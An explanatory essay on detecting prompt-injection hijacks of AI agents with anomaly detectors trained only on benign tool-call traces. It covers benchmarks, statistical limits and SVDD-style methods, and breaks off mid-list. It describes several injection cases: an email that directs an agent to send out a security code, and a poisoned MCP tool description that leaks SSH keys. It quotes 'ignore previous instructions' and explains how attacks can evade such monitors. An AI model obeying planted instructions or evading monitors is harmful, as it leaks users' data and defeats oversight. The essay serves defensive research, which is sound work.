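# Detecting attacks on AI agents with detectors trained only on benign behaviour

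## Why detectors are trained without attack examples

Anomaly detection means learning what normal behaviour looks like and raising an alarm when something departs from it. For AI agents, it offers a way to notice an attack that nobody has seen before. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that read an inbox, pay a bill or run a script, and reading what they return. A one-class detector is an anomaly detector that learns only from normal behaviour, without any examples of attacks.

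Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the day's unread messages. The agent calls a tool to fetch them. One message, from a stranger, tells AI models to find the security code in the inbox and email it to a given address before doing anything else. The agent searches for the code, calls the email tool to send it, and then writes the user a good summary. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from runs like this one. It has 97 user tasks in office work, Slack, travel booking and banking, and originally had 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. It has since grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

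The stranger's paragraph is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the agent reads. It works because the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text and has no formal way to separate instructions from data.

A defender usually works from the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's tool calls and their results. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) write a trace as τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), where each step sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ) holds a tool name, the arguments and the result. The email run has three steps (fetch, search, send), and the user's request required only the fetch. A defender can collect traces without access to the agent's internals. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) designed the detector in *TraceAegis* to use tool calls logged at a network gateway, with no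 access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

A trace leaves out some of what happens during a run. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a compromised script called audit.py. The script creates an unauthorised directory, a later clean-up step deletes it, and the log shows only that the agent ran a script with a harmless name.

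Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs, and the model reads the description to work out how to use the tool. An attacker can therefore hide malicious instructions in the description too. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for this attack and classed it as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. The company's demonstration tool adds two numbers, but its description also includes instructions to read the user's private SSH key and pass its contents in an extra argument called "sidenote".

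In a variant, the malicious tool's poisoned description contains an instruction to send all email from a different, trusted tool to the attacker's address. The agent never has to call the malicious tool, so the trace contains only calls to trusted tools, one of which has the wrong recipient.

### The trouble with collecting attacks

The usual way to build a detector is to train a classifier on many attacked runs and many clean ones. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a defence for systems of several cooperating agents, argues that well-labelled examples are hard to get because real attacks are sparse and camouflaged. It does not support this claim with measurements.

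In April 2026, Google's security staff reported a search that came closer to measuring how common injections are on the public web. They searched Common Crawl, a web archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for known injection phrases, then used a language model to classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the results were pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, or notices asking AI systems to keep away. Only a small number of injections aimed to steal data, and those were crude, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The true number is surely higher, because the search could only find injections that resembled known ones and the archive omits most social media. Still, a detector trained on attacks from the wild would have had few examples to learn from, most of them amateurish.

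Benchmarks can supply attack examples for training a detector only if someone runs the agents and keeps the recordings. They are designed to measure how often attacks succeed against live agents and, as Abbasi and colleagues point out, do not come with labelled traces. Besides AgentDojo, these benchmarks include *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which covers ten scenarios, over 400 tools and 27 types of attack and defence. RAS-Eval, by Fu and colleagues, has 200 normal tasks and 800 attack tasks, and checks formal rules against both the tool calls and the state of the computer during the run.

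Recorded attacks can also be skewed. The AgentDojo set that Abbasi and colleagues assembled from published runs of five models contains 2,294 traces of successful attacks, and a single model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, produced 81.3% of them. A classifier trained on that set would mostly learn how one old model behaves after reading a limited set of injection texts.

Attackers also change their methods. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test an agent powered by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted the known attacks fairly well. A red team, a group playing the attacker, wrote new attacks specifically for that model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest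 existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the team had not designed them for.

In a later public competition, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

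These results concern agents, so they do not directly show that a detector trained on last year's attacks would miss this year's. That is plausible, since an attacker who rewrites an injection to get past the model also changes the detector's input. But the competition also found families of "universal" attacks that worked across models and scenarios, and a detector can usefully learn to recognise recurring attacks from examples.

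Benign traces are much easier to collect than attack traces. Every ordinary run produces one, and it comes from the deployment that needs protecting, with its own tools and users. An agent with a narrow job also tends to repeat the same steps. In Liu and colleagues' running example, a clinic triage agent normally looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and only then turns to a medical department, so a trace that starts with the department stands out.

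### Signatures, labels and normal behaviour

Three approaches to detection use this material differently. Signature matching searches for known signs of an attack, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions". It takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it misses paraphrased attacks and flags harmless text. Google found that most matches from naive searches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

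A supervised detector learns from examples labelled benign or attack, and it can pick up combinations of features that nobody would think to write down as a rule. However, it depends on the attacks in its training set. Abbasi and colleagues trained several supervised detectors on one synthetic benchmark, and none of them ranked AgentDojo traces better than chance. The tools, domains and definition of a successful attack also changed, so the failure can't be attributed to unfamiliar attacks alone. Supervised detectors can also raise many false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier supervised classifier, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that raised an alarm on 66.7% of benign data.

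A one-class detector is trained only on benign traces, so it never learns what an attack is. It learns a function f that assigns each trace τ an anomaly score, which rises as the trace departs from normal behaviour, and it raises an alarm when f(τ) reaches a threshold θ. In the email run, the score might rise because summary requests have never before led to a message to an outside address. The wording of the injection does not affect this. However, an alarm shows only that a trace is unusual, so a user who asks the agent for the first time to forward a summary to an outside accountant may also set it off.

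### Three kinds of training data under one name

Papers on agent security often call a detector "unsupervised", but the word covers at least three situations that call for different degrees of trust.

**Verified benign data** comes from training runs in which someone has confirmed that no attack took place. This takes almost no effort in a benchmark, because researchers can run the user tasks without planting any injections, but a live system's runs have to be reviewed. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes three standard anomaly detectors as unsupervised and fits them "on clean runs only". Selecting clean runs requires knowing which runs were attacked, so the detectors depend on labels to that extent. It is similarly unclear whether TraceAegis needs labels. Liu and colleagues derive its rules from historical normal traces, while *Content-Aware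 Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* lists it as requiring labelled templates for each scenario.

**Unlabelled training data may contain attacks.** Suppose an operator trains a detector on all 10,000 of last month's runs without checking them. If attackers hijacked 1% of those runs, the detector learns normal behaviour from data that includes 100 hijacks. The method then relies on an extra assumption, that attacks are too few and too varied to form a pattern. An attack that succeeds unnoticed every day for a month breaks that assumption, and the detector may learn to treat it as normal.

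**Benign data plus artificial anomalies.** BlindGuard belongs here. Miao and colleagues start from normal interactions and turn each agent's response into a vector x, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a random selection of agents they then make a pseudo-anomaly, an artificial abnormal example:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

The vector ε is random noise. Dividing it by its length leaves only a direction, and α sets how far the example moves in that direction, in proportion to the length of x. Training pulls normal vectors together and pushes the altered ones away. This process uses no real attacks, but it assumes that a compromised agent's responses will differ in meaning from those of its neighbours. Miao and colleagues say they avoid a plain two-class classifier because synthetic anomalies differ from real ones.

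Attack data can also influence a detector after fitting. A researcher may fit a detector on benign traces only, then choose the threshold, or a setting like α, by trying values until known attacks trigger the alarm. The detector's measured performance on those attacks is then weak evidence of how well it will detect new ones. For any published detector, it is therefore worth checking what data was used at each stage.

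The terms for unusual data are also used loosely. "Anomaly" is the broadest and covers anything that departs from an expected pattern, including odd items in the training data. "Novelty" usually implies that the training data were clean and the odd item arrived later. "Out-of-distribution" is a statistical term for an item that is unlikely to have come from the process that produced the training data. None of these terms means "attack". The request about the accountant could fit all three. A hijacked agent could still use its usual tools in the usual order, in which case none of the terms might apply.

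The idea is much older than language models. Dorothy Denning's "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987) proposed comparing a computer system's audit records with statistical profiles of past use, on the hypothesis that break-ins would show up as abnormal use. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied the idea to Unix programs, using short sequences of system calls as the profile of normal behaviour. The term "one-class classification" is usually traced to a 1996 paper on neural networks by Moya and Hush. Engineers had already faced a shortage of failure examples in machinery, where they had plenty of recordings of healthy helicopter gearboxes and very few of failing ones.

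### How to read a detector's results

Most of the usual measures come from four counts. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 runs, of which attackers hijacked 50.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign runs | 19 | 931 | 950 |

- The **detection rate**, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm: 40/50, or 80%.
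- The **false-positive rate** is the share of benign runs that raise an alarm: 19/950, or 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real attacks: 40/59, or about 68%. It falls when attacks become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, here about 0.73. It ignores the 931 benign runs that correctly raised no alarm.

All four depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign run, with ties counting half. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the attack scores higher in 42,750 of them. Random scoring would give 0.5. A high AUROC means that a detector ranks runs well, but not necessarily that anyone can find a usable threshold.

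Attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. If the 50 hijacks came out of 200 attempts, the rate is 25%. It describes the agent and any defences that block actions during the run, and it depends on how many times the attacker can try. When CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

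The table omits the 150 failed attempts in this example. They are neither benign runs nor hijacks, because the agent read planted instructions but did not carry them out. How an evaluation counts them changes its false-positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues scored the 4,987 unsuccessful attacks in their AgentDojo recordings separately.

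## When an unseen attack looks unusual, and when it does not

A one-class detector catches an unfamiliar attack only if the attack produces behaviour that is rare among benign runs. Probability theory lets us state this condition exactly and work out what a defender loses without attack data.

Suppose a defender reduces each trace to one number x, such as the amount of data the agent sent out. The benign density p₀(x) describes how thickly benign runs cluster around x, and the attack density p₁(x) does the same for attacks. The defender can tolerate false alarms on 1% of benign runs and wants to catch as many attacks as possible. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best rule is to raise an alarm where the likelihood ratio

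Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

is highest, adding values of x to the alarm region until the 1% runs out. Each value costs p₀(x) in false alarms and buys p₁(x) in detections, so the defender starts with the best bargains.

A defender with only benign traces can estimate p₀, the distribution of benign behaviour, but not p₁, the distribution of attacks. Such a defender usually raises an alarm wherever p₀(x) is low. This matches the Neyman-Pearson rule if p₁ is the same everywhere, because the likelihood ratio Λ(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) is then a constant divided by p₀(x). Flagging rare behaviour therefore assumes that attacks are spread evenly over everything an agent might do.

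### What "evenly" means

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) defines anomalies relative to an explicit reference distribution µ over all possible observations. The function h(x) is the benign density relative to µ, so h(x) = 3 means that benign runs produce x three times as often as µ does. An observation is anomalous when h(x) ≤ ρ, a threshold that the defender picks. The choice of µ therefore matters as much as the choice of ρ, yet many popular methods, including nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take µ to be uniform.

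Steinwart and colleagues also proved that finding the region where h(x) > ρ is the same problem as training an ordinary two-class classifier. Take the benign examples, add artificial ones drawn from µ, and mix them so that benign examples make up a share s = 1/(1 + ρ). The probability that an example with value x is benign is then

P(benign | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

and this exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. With ρ = 0.25, for instance, the mix holds four benign examples for every artificial one.

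A detector that flags low density behaves like a supervised detector trained on artificial attacks drawn from µ. The pseudo-anomalies that Miao and colleagues made by adding noise to benign responses play a similar role. Each detector catches real attacks to the extent that they fall where the artificial examples outnumber the benign ones.

In an experiment with images, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

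How well a defender can test the detector in advance also depends on µ. Steinwart and colleagues knew of no method for estimating, from benign data alone, how closely a detector's boundary matches the true one, and strongly believed that none could exist. The error rate of the equivalent classifier is easy to estimate because artificial examples are easy to generate. But it measures performance against examples drawn from µ, and real attackers have no reason to follow that distribution.

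### Three attacks on the same detector

Let x be a measurement that follows a bell curve over benign runs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector uses |x|, the distance from the average, as its anomaly score and raises an alarm when it exceeds 2.576, which happens in 1% of benign runs. The table compares this detector with the best possible test at the same false-positive rate for three kinds of attack, each with its own bell curve. To build the best test, a defender would have to know how the attack's measurements are distributed.

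| Attack measurements | Caught by the one-class detector | Caught by the best test | AUROC of the one-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 92% | 95% | 0.995 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 6% | 9% | 0.64 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | About 1 in 4 million | 2% | 0.30 |

Against the attack with mean 4, the one-class detector does almost as well as the best test, despite having no attack data. The best test flags only high values of x, while the one-class detector also flags low values, which account for half its false alarms. This hardly affects detection because the attack's values are usually far above the benign ones.

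The attack with mean 1 goes undetected most of the time, and knowing its distribution would barely improve detection. Benign runs and attacks overlap too much in this measurement for any rule to separate them, so the defender needs to measure something else.

Attacks with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 tend to fall closer to the benign average than benign runs do. A hijack that always sends an average amount of data would look like this. The one-class detector generally scores such attacks as less suspicious than benign runs, so its AUROC falls below 0.5. The best test would raise an alarm only when x is almost exactly 0, but a defender with no attack data has no reason to try that.

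These figures are the same for new and well-known attacks. Either kind is easy to catch if its mean is 4 and nearly undetectable if its mean is 0.

### Four assumptions

In practice, a defender has to estimate the benign density from past runs and apply it to future ones. The detector works only if four conditions hold.

A detector trained only on benign runs can catch an attack only if the attack differs from those runs in something the detector measures. A detector that records only the order of tool names will miss an email redirected by a poisoned tool description, since only the recipient changes. Li and colleagues showed the same failure with an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. They tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far each picture was from the training images in the network's internal features, and got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.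 The classifier's training had not required it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

Measuring more things only partly solves the problem, because irrelevant measurements obscure useful ones. When Li and colleagues restricted the distance calculation to the most informative directions in the feature space, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four image models. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions. In one model, the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others.

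The benign data must also cover rare legitimate behaviour. Suppose one legitimate run in a thousand is a year-end audit that uses a tool in an odd way. A training set of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such audit, and the first one the detector sees will then probably set off a false alarm. An agent with a broad job has many rare tasks, and even if each is unlikely on a given day, together they can cause regular false alarms. More training data helps, provided that someone checks that it is benign.

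The checking matters because the training data must be clean. Suppose 1% of the training runs are attacks that cluster around x = 4. In the example above, the detector raises an alarm where the density is below about 0.014. If the attacks vary, with standard deviation 1, they raise the learned density at x = 4 from 0.0001 to 0.004, which is still low enough for an alarm. If they are nearly identical, with standard deviation 0.1, the density there rises to 0.04 and the detector accepts the next one as normal. An operator who estimates only that 1% of the data is contaminated therefore cannot tell whether the detector is safe.

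Finally, normal behaviour must stay roughly the same. If a new version of the model shifts every benign run up by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 6%. This matches the detection rate for attacks with mean 1, because the harmless update and the attack produce identical measurements and the detector has no other information to distinguish them.

An attacker may also deliberately imitate normal behaviour, in which case the attack may not differ in anything the detector measures.

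### New attacks and unusual behaviour

Researchers often present anomaly detection as a way to catch zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor knows about it. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, question whether such attacks involve new behaviour. They compiled 937 unique records of zero-day vulnerabilities and identified what was new in each of 42 incidents they had collected themselves. They concluded that the vulnerabilities were new, but that the attackers then mostly did familiar things.

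Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. An attacker could make a server fetch code from elsewhere and run it by getting the server to log a specially written piece of text. Running code on someone else's server is one of the oldest goals in computer security, but nobody had previously known that a logging library could be used to do it.

Part of this conclusion follows from the definitions. Jibunoh and colleagues define a zero-day attack as one that exploits an unknown flaw, and their two largest sources are databases of such flaws, which helps explain why every record involves one. They also point out that nobody reported a machine-learning detector finding Log4Shell in the eight years before its disclosure. This is weak evidence, because a flaw that nobody exploits causes no unusual activity for a detector to find.

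An attack can be familiar to security analysts and still be unusual for the system it hits. A server whose logging library has never fetched code from an unknown address would probably look very unusual the first time that happened. A one-class detector compares the attack only with that server's past behaviour. Jibunoh and colleagues say that several famous attacks "often exhibit statistically normal behavior", which would be a problem for one-class detectors, but they don't measure this. Their paper gives good reason to distrust the claim that anomaly detectors catch zero-day attacks in general, but it doesn't establish how many such attacks a particular detector would miss.

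Harmless behaviour can also be new, like the first email to the outside accountant. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, gave this as one reason network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite extensive research. The closed-world assumption is that everything outside the known examples belongs to the opposite class. Anyone who counts an anomaly detector's alarms as attacks makes this assumption, which would be justified only if the training data contained every kind of legitimate activity. Network traffic is far too varied for that. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between reporting that something is abnormal and telling an operator whether it is harmful and what to do about it.

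*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses "closed-world" in another sense, for the assumption that every future attack will belong to a class the detector has already seen. Its neural network gathers benign traffic around a central direction and scores new traffic by its angle from that direction. The paper claims to avoid the closed-world assumption because the network does not model malicious traffic explicitly. But the network trains on malicious samples, so it isn't a one-class detector. It would also give a high score to a new kind of harmless traffic that landed far from the central direction, which is the problem Sommer and Paxson had in mind.

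### How the description of the data changes the ranking

So far the measurement x has been taken as given, but in practice someone has to choose it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this choice can determine which observations count as rare, even if the defender knows the benign density perfectly.

Replace x with z = f(x), where f is invertible, so that no information is lost. The density changes to

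p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f stretches the scale and rises where f compresses it. Suppose f converts each measurement to the share of benign runs below it. In the example above, an average run with x = 0 becomes 0.5, and an attack with x = 4 becomes 0.99997. On this new scale benign runs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere and the attack is no rarer than the average run. A defender could still catch exactly the same attacks as before by raising an alarm below 0.005 and above 0.995, but low density would no longer be a reason to choose those limits.

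Le Lan and Dinh proved that, under mild conditions, an invertible transformation of the data can always be found that gives each point any chosen density, and so produces any ranking of normal and abnormal observations. With two or more measurements, a transformation can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the data to a standard bell curve, a common step in machine learning, therefore doesn't prevent such swaps.

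These are worst cases, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design features to mislead a detector. But people usually choose features for reasons such as convenience, and the resulting densities may not match what people consider suspicious.

The proof covers continuous measurements, and tool calls are discrete, but Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories has a similar effect. Suppose 10% of an agent's calls send an email. If the detector records only tool names, sending an email is common and raises no concern. If it also records the recipient's domain, a message to an unfamiliar company might be one call in 10,000. If it records the full address, a message to a colleague who joined yesterday is just as unfamiliar as one to an attacker. The same call can therefore look common or rare, depending on which categories the designer chose.

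The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because a change of scale divides p₀ and p₁ by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore favour methods that compare the benign density with an explicit background density, even though the background, like Steinwart and colleagues' µ, is a guess about how anomalies behave. Le Lan and Dinh also cite a concurrent result that no test beats chance at distinguishing a known distribution from a completely unspecified one.

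### Strange data with high likelihood

Deep generative models, neural networks that learn the distribution of complex data such as images, once seemed a promising way to estimate the benign density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that they can fail at this. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images rather than their content. The paper's analysis of one simplified type of model implied that the problem would persist whatever parameter values training produced.

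A year later, the same group offered an explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). When data have many dimensions, the most likely point can be very different from anything that occurs. For example, if an observation consists of 1,000 independent measurements, each following the standard bell curve, the point with the highest density has every measurement at exactly 0. But almost all observations lie about 32 units away from that point (the square root of 1,000), because some measurements always come out high or low. A detector that looks for low density would rate a run with every measurement at exactly 0 as the most normal run possible, even though such a run would be extraordinary.

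A typicality test fixes this by raising an alarm when the log-density is far from its usual value in either direction. The attack in the table with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 was nearly impossible to catch with a single measurement. If 1,000 independent measurements all behaved like that, the attack would lie about 16 units from the centre instead of the usual 32, and a typicality test would catch it almost every time.

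The test worked in many of the difficult image cases, but Nalisnick and colleagues reported that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. Le Lan and Dinh showed that changing how the data is represented can make typicality tests fail too.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Le Lan and Dinh argue that failures can occur even with a perfect density model. Concurrent work they cite attributes the failures to errors in the learned densities, assuming that familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap at all. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because adding even slight random noise to the images would make the two sets overlap.

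Agent traces have a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a model gives each ordinary step in a run a probability of 0.5. A benign run of ten ordinary steps then has a probability of about 0.001. A hijacked run with two ordinary steps and one rare step of probability 0.05 has a probability of 0.0125, about thirteen times higher. The hijacked run looks more normal only because it is shorter, so a usable score has to account for length.

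### Whether benign data can ever be enough

Li and colleagues conclude from failures like these that what a detector measures can differ from whether an input came from a different distribution. Most of their paper concerns detectors built from image classifiers, which measure whether the classifier is uncertain or its features are unusual. They extend the argument to density models with an example much like the one in the table. Familiar data have mean 0 and unfamiliar data have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate model of the familiar data flags both high and low values and reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the mean far below all the data does better. Its density falls steadily as values rise, so it ranks high values as the most suspicious, and its AUROC approaches 0.92, the best any method could achieve on these data.

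In experiments on real image features, making a density model fit the familiar data worse steadily improved its detection of unfamiliar data. Fitting a detector more closely to benign traces may therefore not help it catch more attacks.

Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training generally helps, but they found that progress on hard cases was very slow even with larger models. They trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, using features from the largest model they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data. It still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and no detector using those features could have done better. They also object to averaging over many plausible models and treating their disagreement as a warning, because this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.

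A defender could accept their argument and still want a one-class detector. They distinguish detecting a different distribution from anomaly detection, which looks for observations that differ markedly from the rest. Low density is a reasonable sign that a run is rare, at least once someone has chosen a sensible representation. If rare runs are few and easy to review, an operator may be satisfied with knowing which runs are rare. But it would be a mistake to read the score as the probability of an attack.

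Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied the same issue using learning theory. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the data grow, whatever the distributions are. They proved that out-of-distribution detection cannot meet this standard, although an ordinary classifier can meet it for any distribution.

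A detector can be perfect on benign runs by never raising an alarm, or perfect on attacks by always raising one, but no single rule can be perfect on both where the two kinds of run overlap. The right compromise then depends on attack data that the algorithm never sees. An extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that even without overlap, one-class detection with a finite number of possible observations is learnable only if the algorithm can choose from almost every possible rule. With just 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible observations, and the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of that number. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, and that different settings need different algorithms.

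That standard is demanding because one algorithm must succeed against every distribution in an enormous family, whereas a defender has to protect only one deployment. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the standard by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri found that a lack of overlap between benign behaviour and attacks is still not enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection becomes learnable if benign behaviour and attacks are also separated by at least a known distance τ. It is also learnable without this gap if the two do not overlap and either the benign or the attack density is smooth enough.

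If the gap is known, the detector accepts a new observation that lies within τ of a benign training example and raises an alarm otherwise. It never accepts an attack, because no attack can be that close to a benign run, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the benign region. To use this result, a defender of an AI agent would need a distance measure that leaves such a gap between benign and hijacked traces. Such a measure may be hard to find, because a message to an attacker may differ from a message to a new colleague only in the address.

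## How normal examples become an anomaly score

A detector scores a new run by comparing it with past benign runs. The many rules for making this comparison differ mainly in the shape they assume normal data to have.

Suppose an office agent has completed eight runs and someone has checked that none contained an attack. For each run, the defender records the number of tool calls and the number of writes, meaning calls that change something, such as sending an email or editing a file:

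(3, 0), (5, 1), (7, 3), (8, 2), (8, 4), (9, 3), (11, 5), (13, 6)

The average run makes 8 calls, 3 of them writes, and longer runs make more writes. In one new run, a planted instruction turns a short lookup into 5 calls, 4 of them writes. In another, a user requests a legitimate job slightly larger than any before it, which takes 14 calls, 7 of them writes.

Each of the hijacked run's numbers is normal by itself, but the combination is unusual because no short benign run wrote so much. The large job exceeds the previous range on both counts but keeps the usual proportion of writes. A good score should be much higher for the hijacked run than for the large job.

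### Boundaries around normal runs

Support vector data description (SVDD), introduced by David Tax and Robert Duin, encloses the benign runs in the smallest possible sphere and raises an alarm for anything outside it. With n runs, centre c and radius R, it solves

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²)

The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second penalises each training run left outside. The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, controls the trade-off. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) shows that at most a fraction ν of the training runs fall outside the sphere, and at least a fraction ν fall outside it or on its surface.

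With ν = 0.1, none of the eight runs can fall outside, since a tenth of eight is less than one. The sphere, here a circle, has its centre at (8, 3) and a radius of 5.83, and passes through the smallest and largest runs. With ν = 0.3, the radius shrinks to 3.61, which leaves two runs outside and two on the edge. So ν roughly sets the false-positive rate on the training data. An operator who suspects that a few training runs are attacks can also use ν to leave some runs out.

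Neither circle works. The hijack lies 3.16 from the centre, inside both, while the large job lies 7.21 away, outside both. A circle suits data that spread equally in all directions, but these runs lie along a narrow diagonal. This leaves most of the circle empty, including the area where the hijack falls.

A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two runs, allows other shapes. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

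k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

which equals 1 for identical runs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter γ sets how quickly it falls. Using a kernel amounts to moving each run x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, where the dot product of two points equals the similarity of the two runs. A sphere in that space can correspond to an irregular outline around the original data.

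The one-class support vector machine (SVM) of Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues uses a flat surface in that space instead of a sphere. It places the surface as far from the origin as possible while keeping most benign runs on the far side:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w gives the direction of the surface, ρ its offset, and ξᵢ the amount by which run i falls short of it. The anomaly score is ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, and a positive score raises an alarm. The origin represents attacks because a run that resembles none of the training runs has a dot product with w close to the origin's value of zero. The parameter ν means the same as in SVDD, and with a Gaussian kernel the two methods produce the same boundary.

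The result depends heavily on γ. When ν = 1, all eight training runs get equal weight, so the score depends only on a new run's average similarity to them. With γ = 0.1, the average is 0.25 for the hijack and 0.14 for the large job, so the large job looks more anomalous. With γ = 1, the average is 0.0009 for the hijack and 0.017 for the large job, so the hijack looks more anomalous.

Researchers can't tell from benign data alone which γ is right, and they often use known anomalies to choose it. When Ruff and colleagues tested the one-class SVM as a baseline, they picked the γ that performed best on a tenth of the test samples, and acknowledged that this gave the method a small supervised advantage. In a worked example on thyroid disease in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues chose γ with a validation set that included nine labelled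 anomalies. A defender with no recorded attacks can't choose γ in either of these ways.

Kernel methods also need much more time and memory as the number of runs grows, because standard training compares every pair of runs. With 10,000 runs, the table of similarities has 100 million entries.

### Deep SVDD and the collapse to a constant

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network φ(x; W), where W stands for the network's weights. Ruff and colleagues train the network to place benign runs close to a fixed centre c:

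minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²

The second term keeps the weights small by adding up their squares across every layer l. The anomaly score is ‖φ(x; W) − c‖², the squared distance of φ(x; W) from the centre c. A second version of the objective also fits a radius, and ν controls the trade-off between a smaller radius and fewer training points outside it.

The simplest network has two weights and outputs a single number, w₁ × calls + w₂ × writes. If c = 1 and λ = 0, training on the eight runs gives w₁ = 0.228 and w₂ = −0.293. No benign run then scores above 0.13. The large job scores 0.02 and the hijack scores 1.07. Training keeps the outputs close together by finding a combination of calls and writes that stays fairly constant across benign runs, and this combination has a different value for the hijack.

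Most networks also add a constant, called a bias term, to each output. If this one had a bias term, training could set both weights to 0 and the constant to 1. The network would then output exactly 1 for every run, which would solve the training problem perfectly but give the hijack a score of 0, the same as every other run.

Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and they proved that it can happen in three ways:

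- If training can move the centre, setting all weights to zero and moving the centre to the resulting output gives a perfect solution.
- If any hidden layer has a bias term, the network can produce the centre whatever the input, as in the example.
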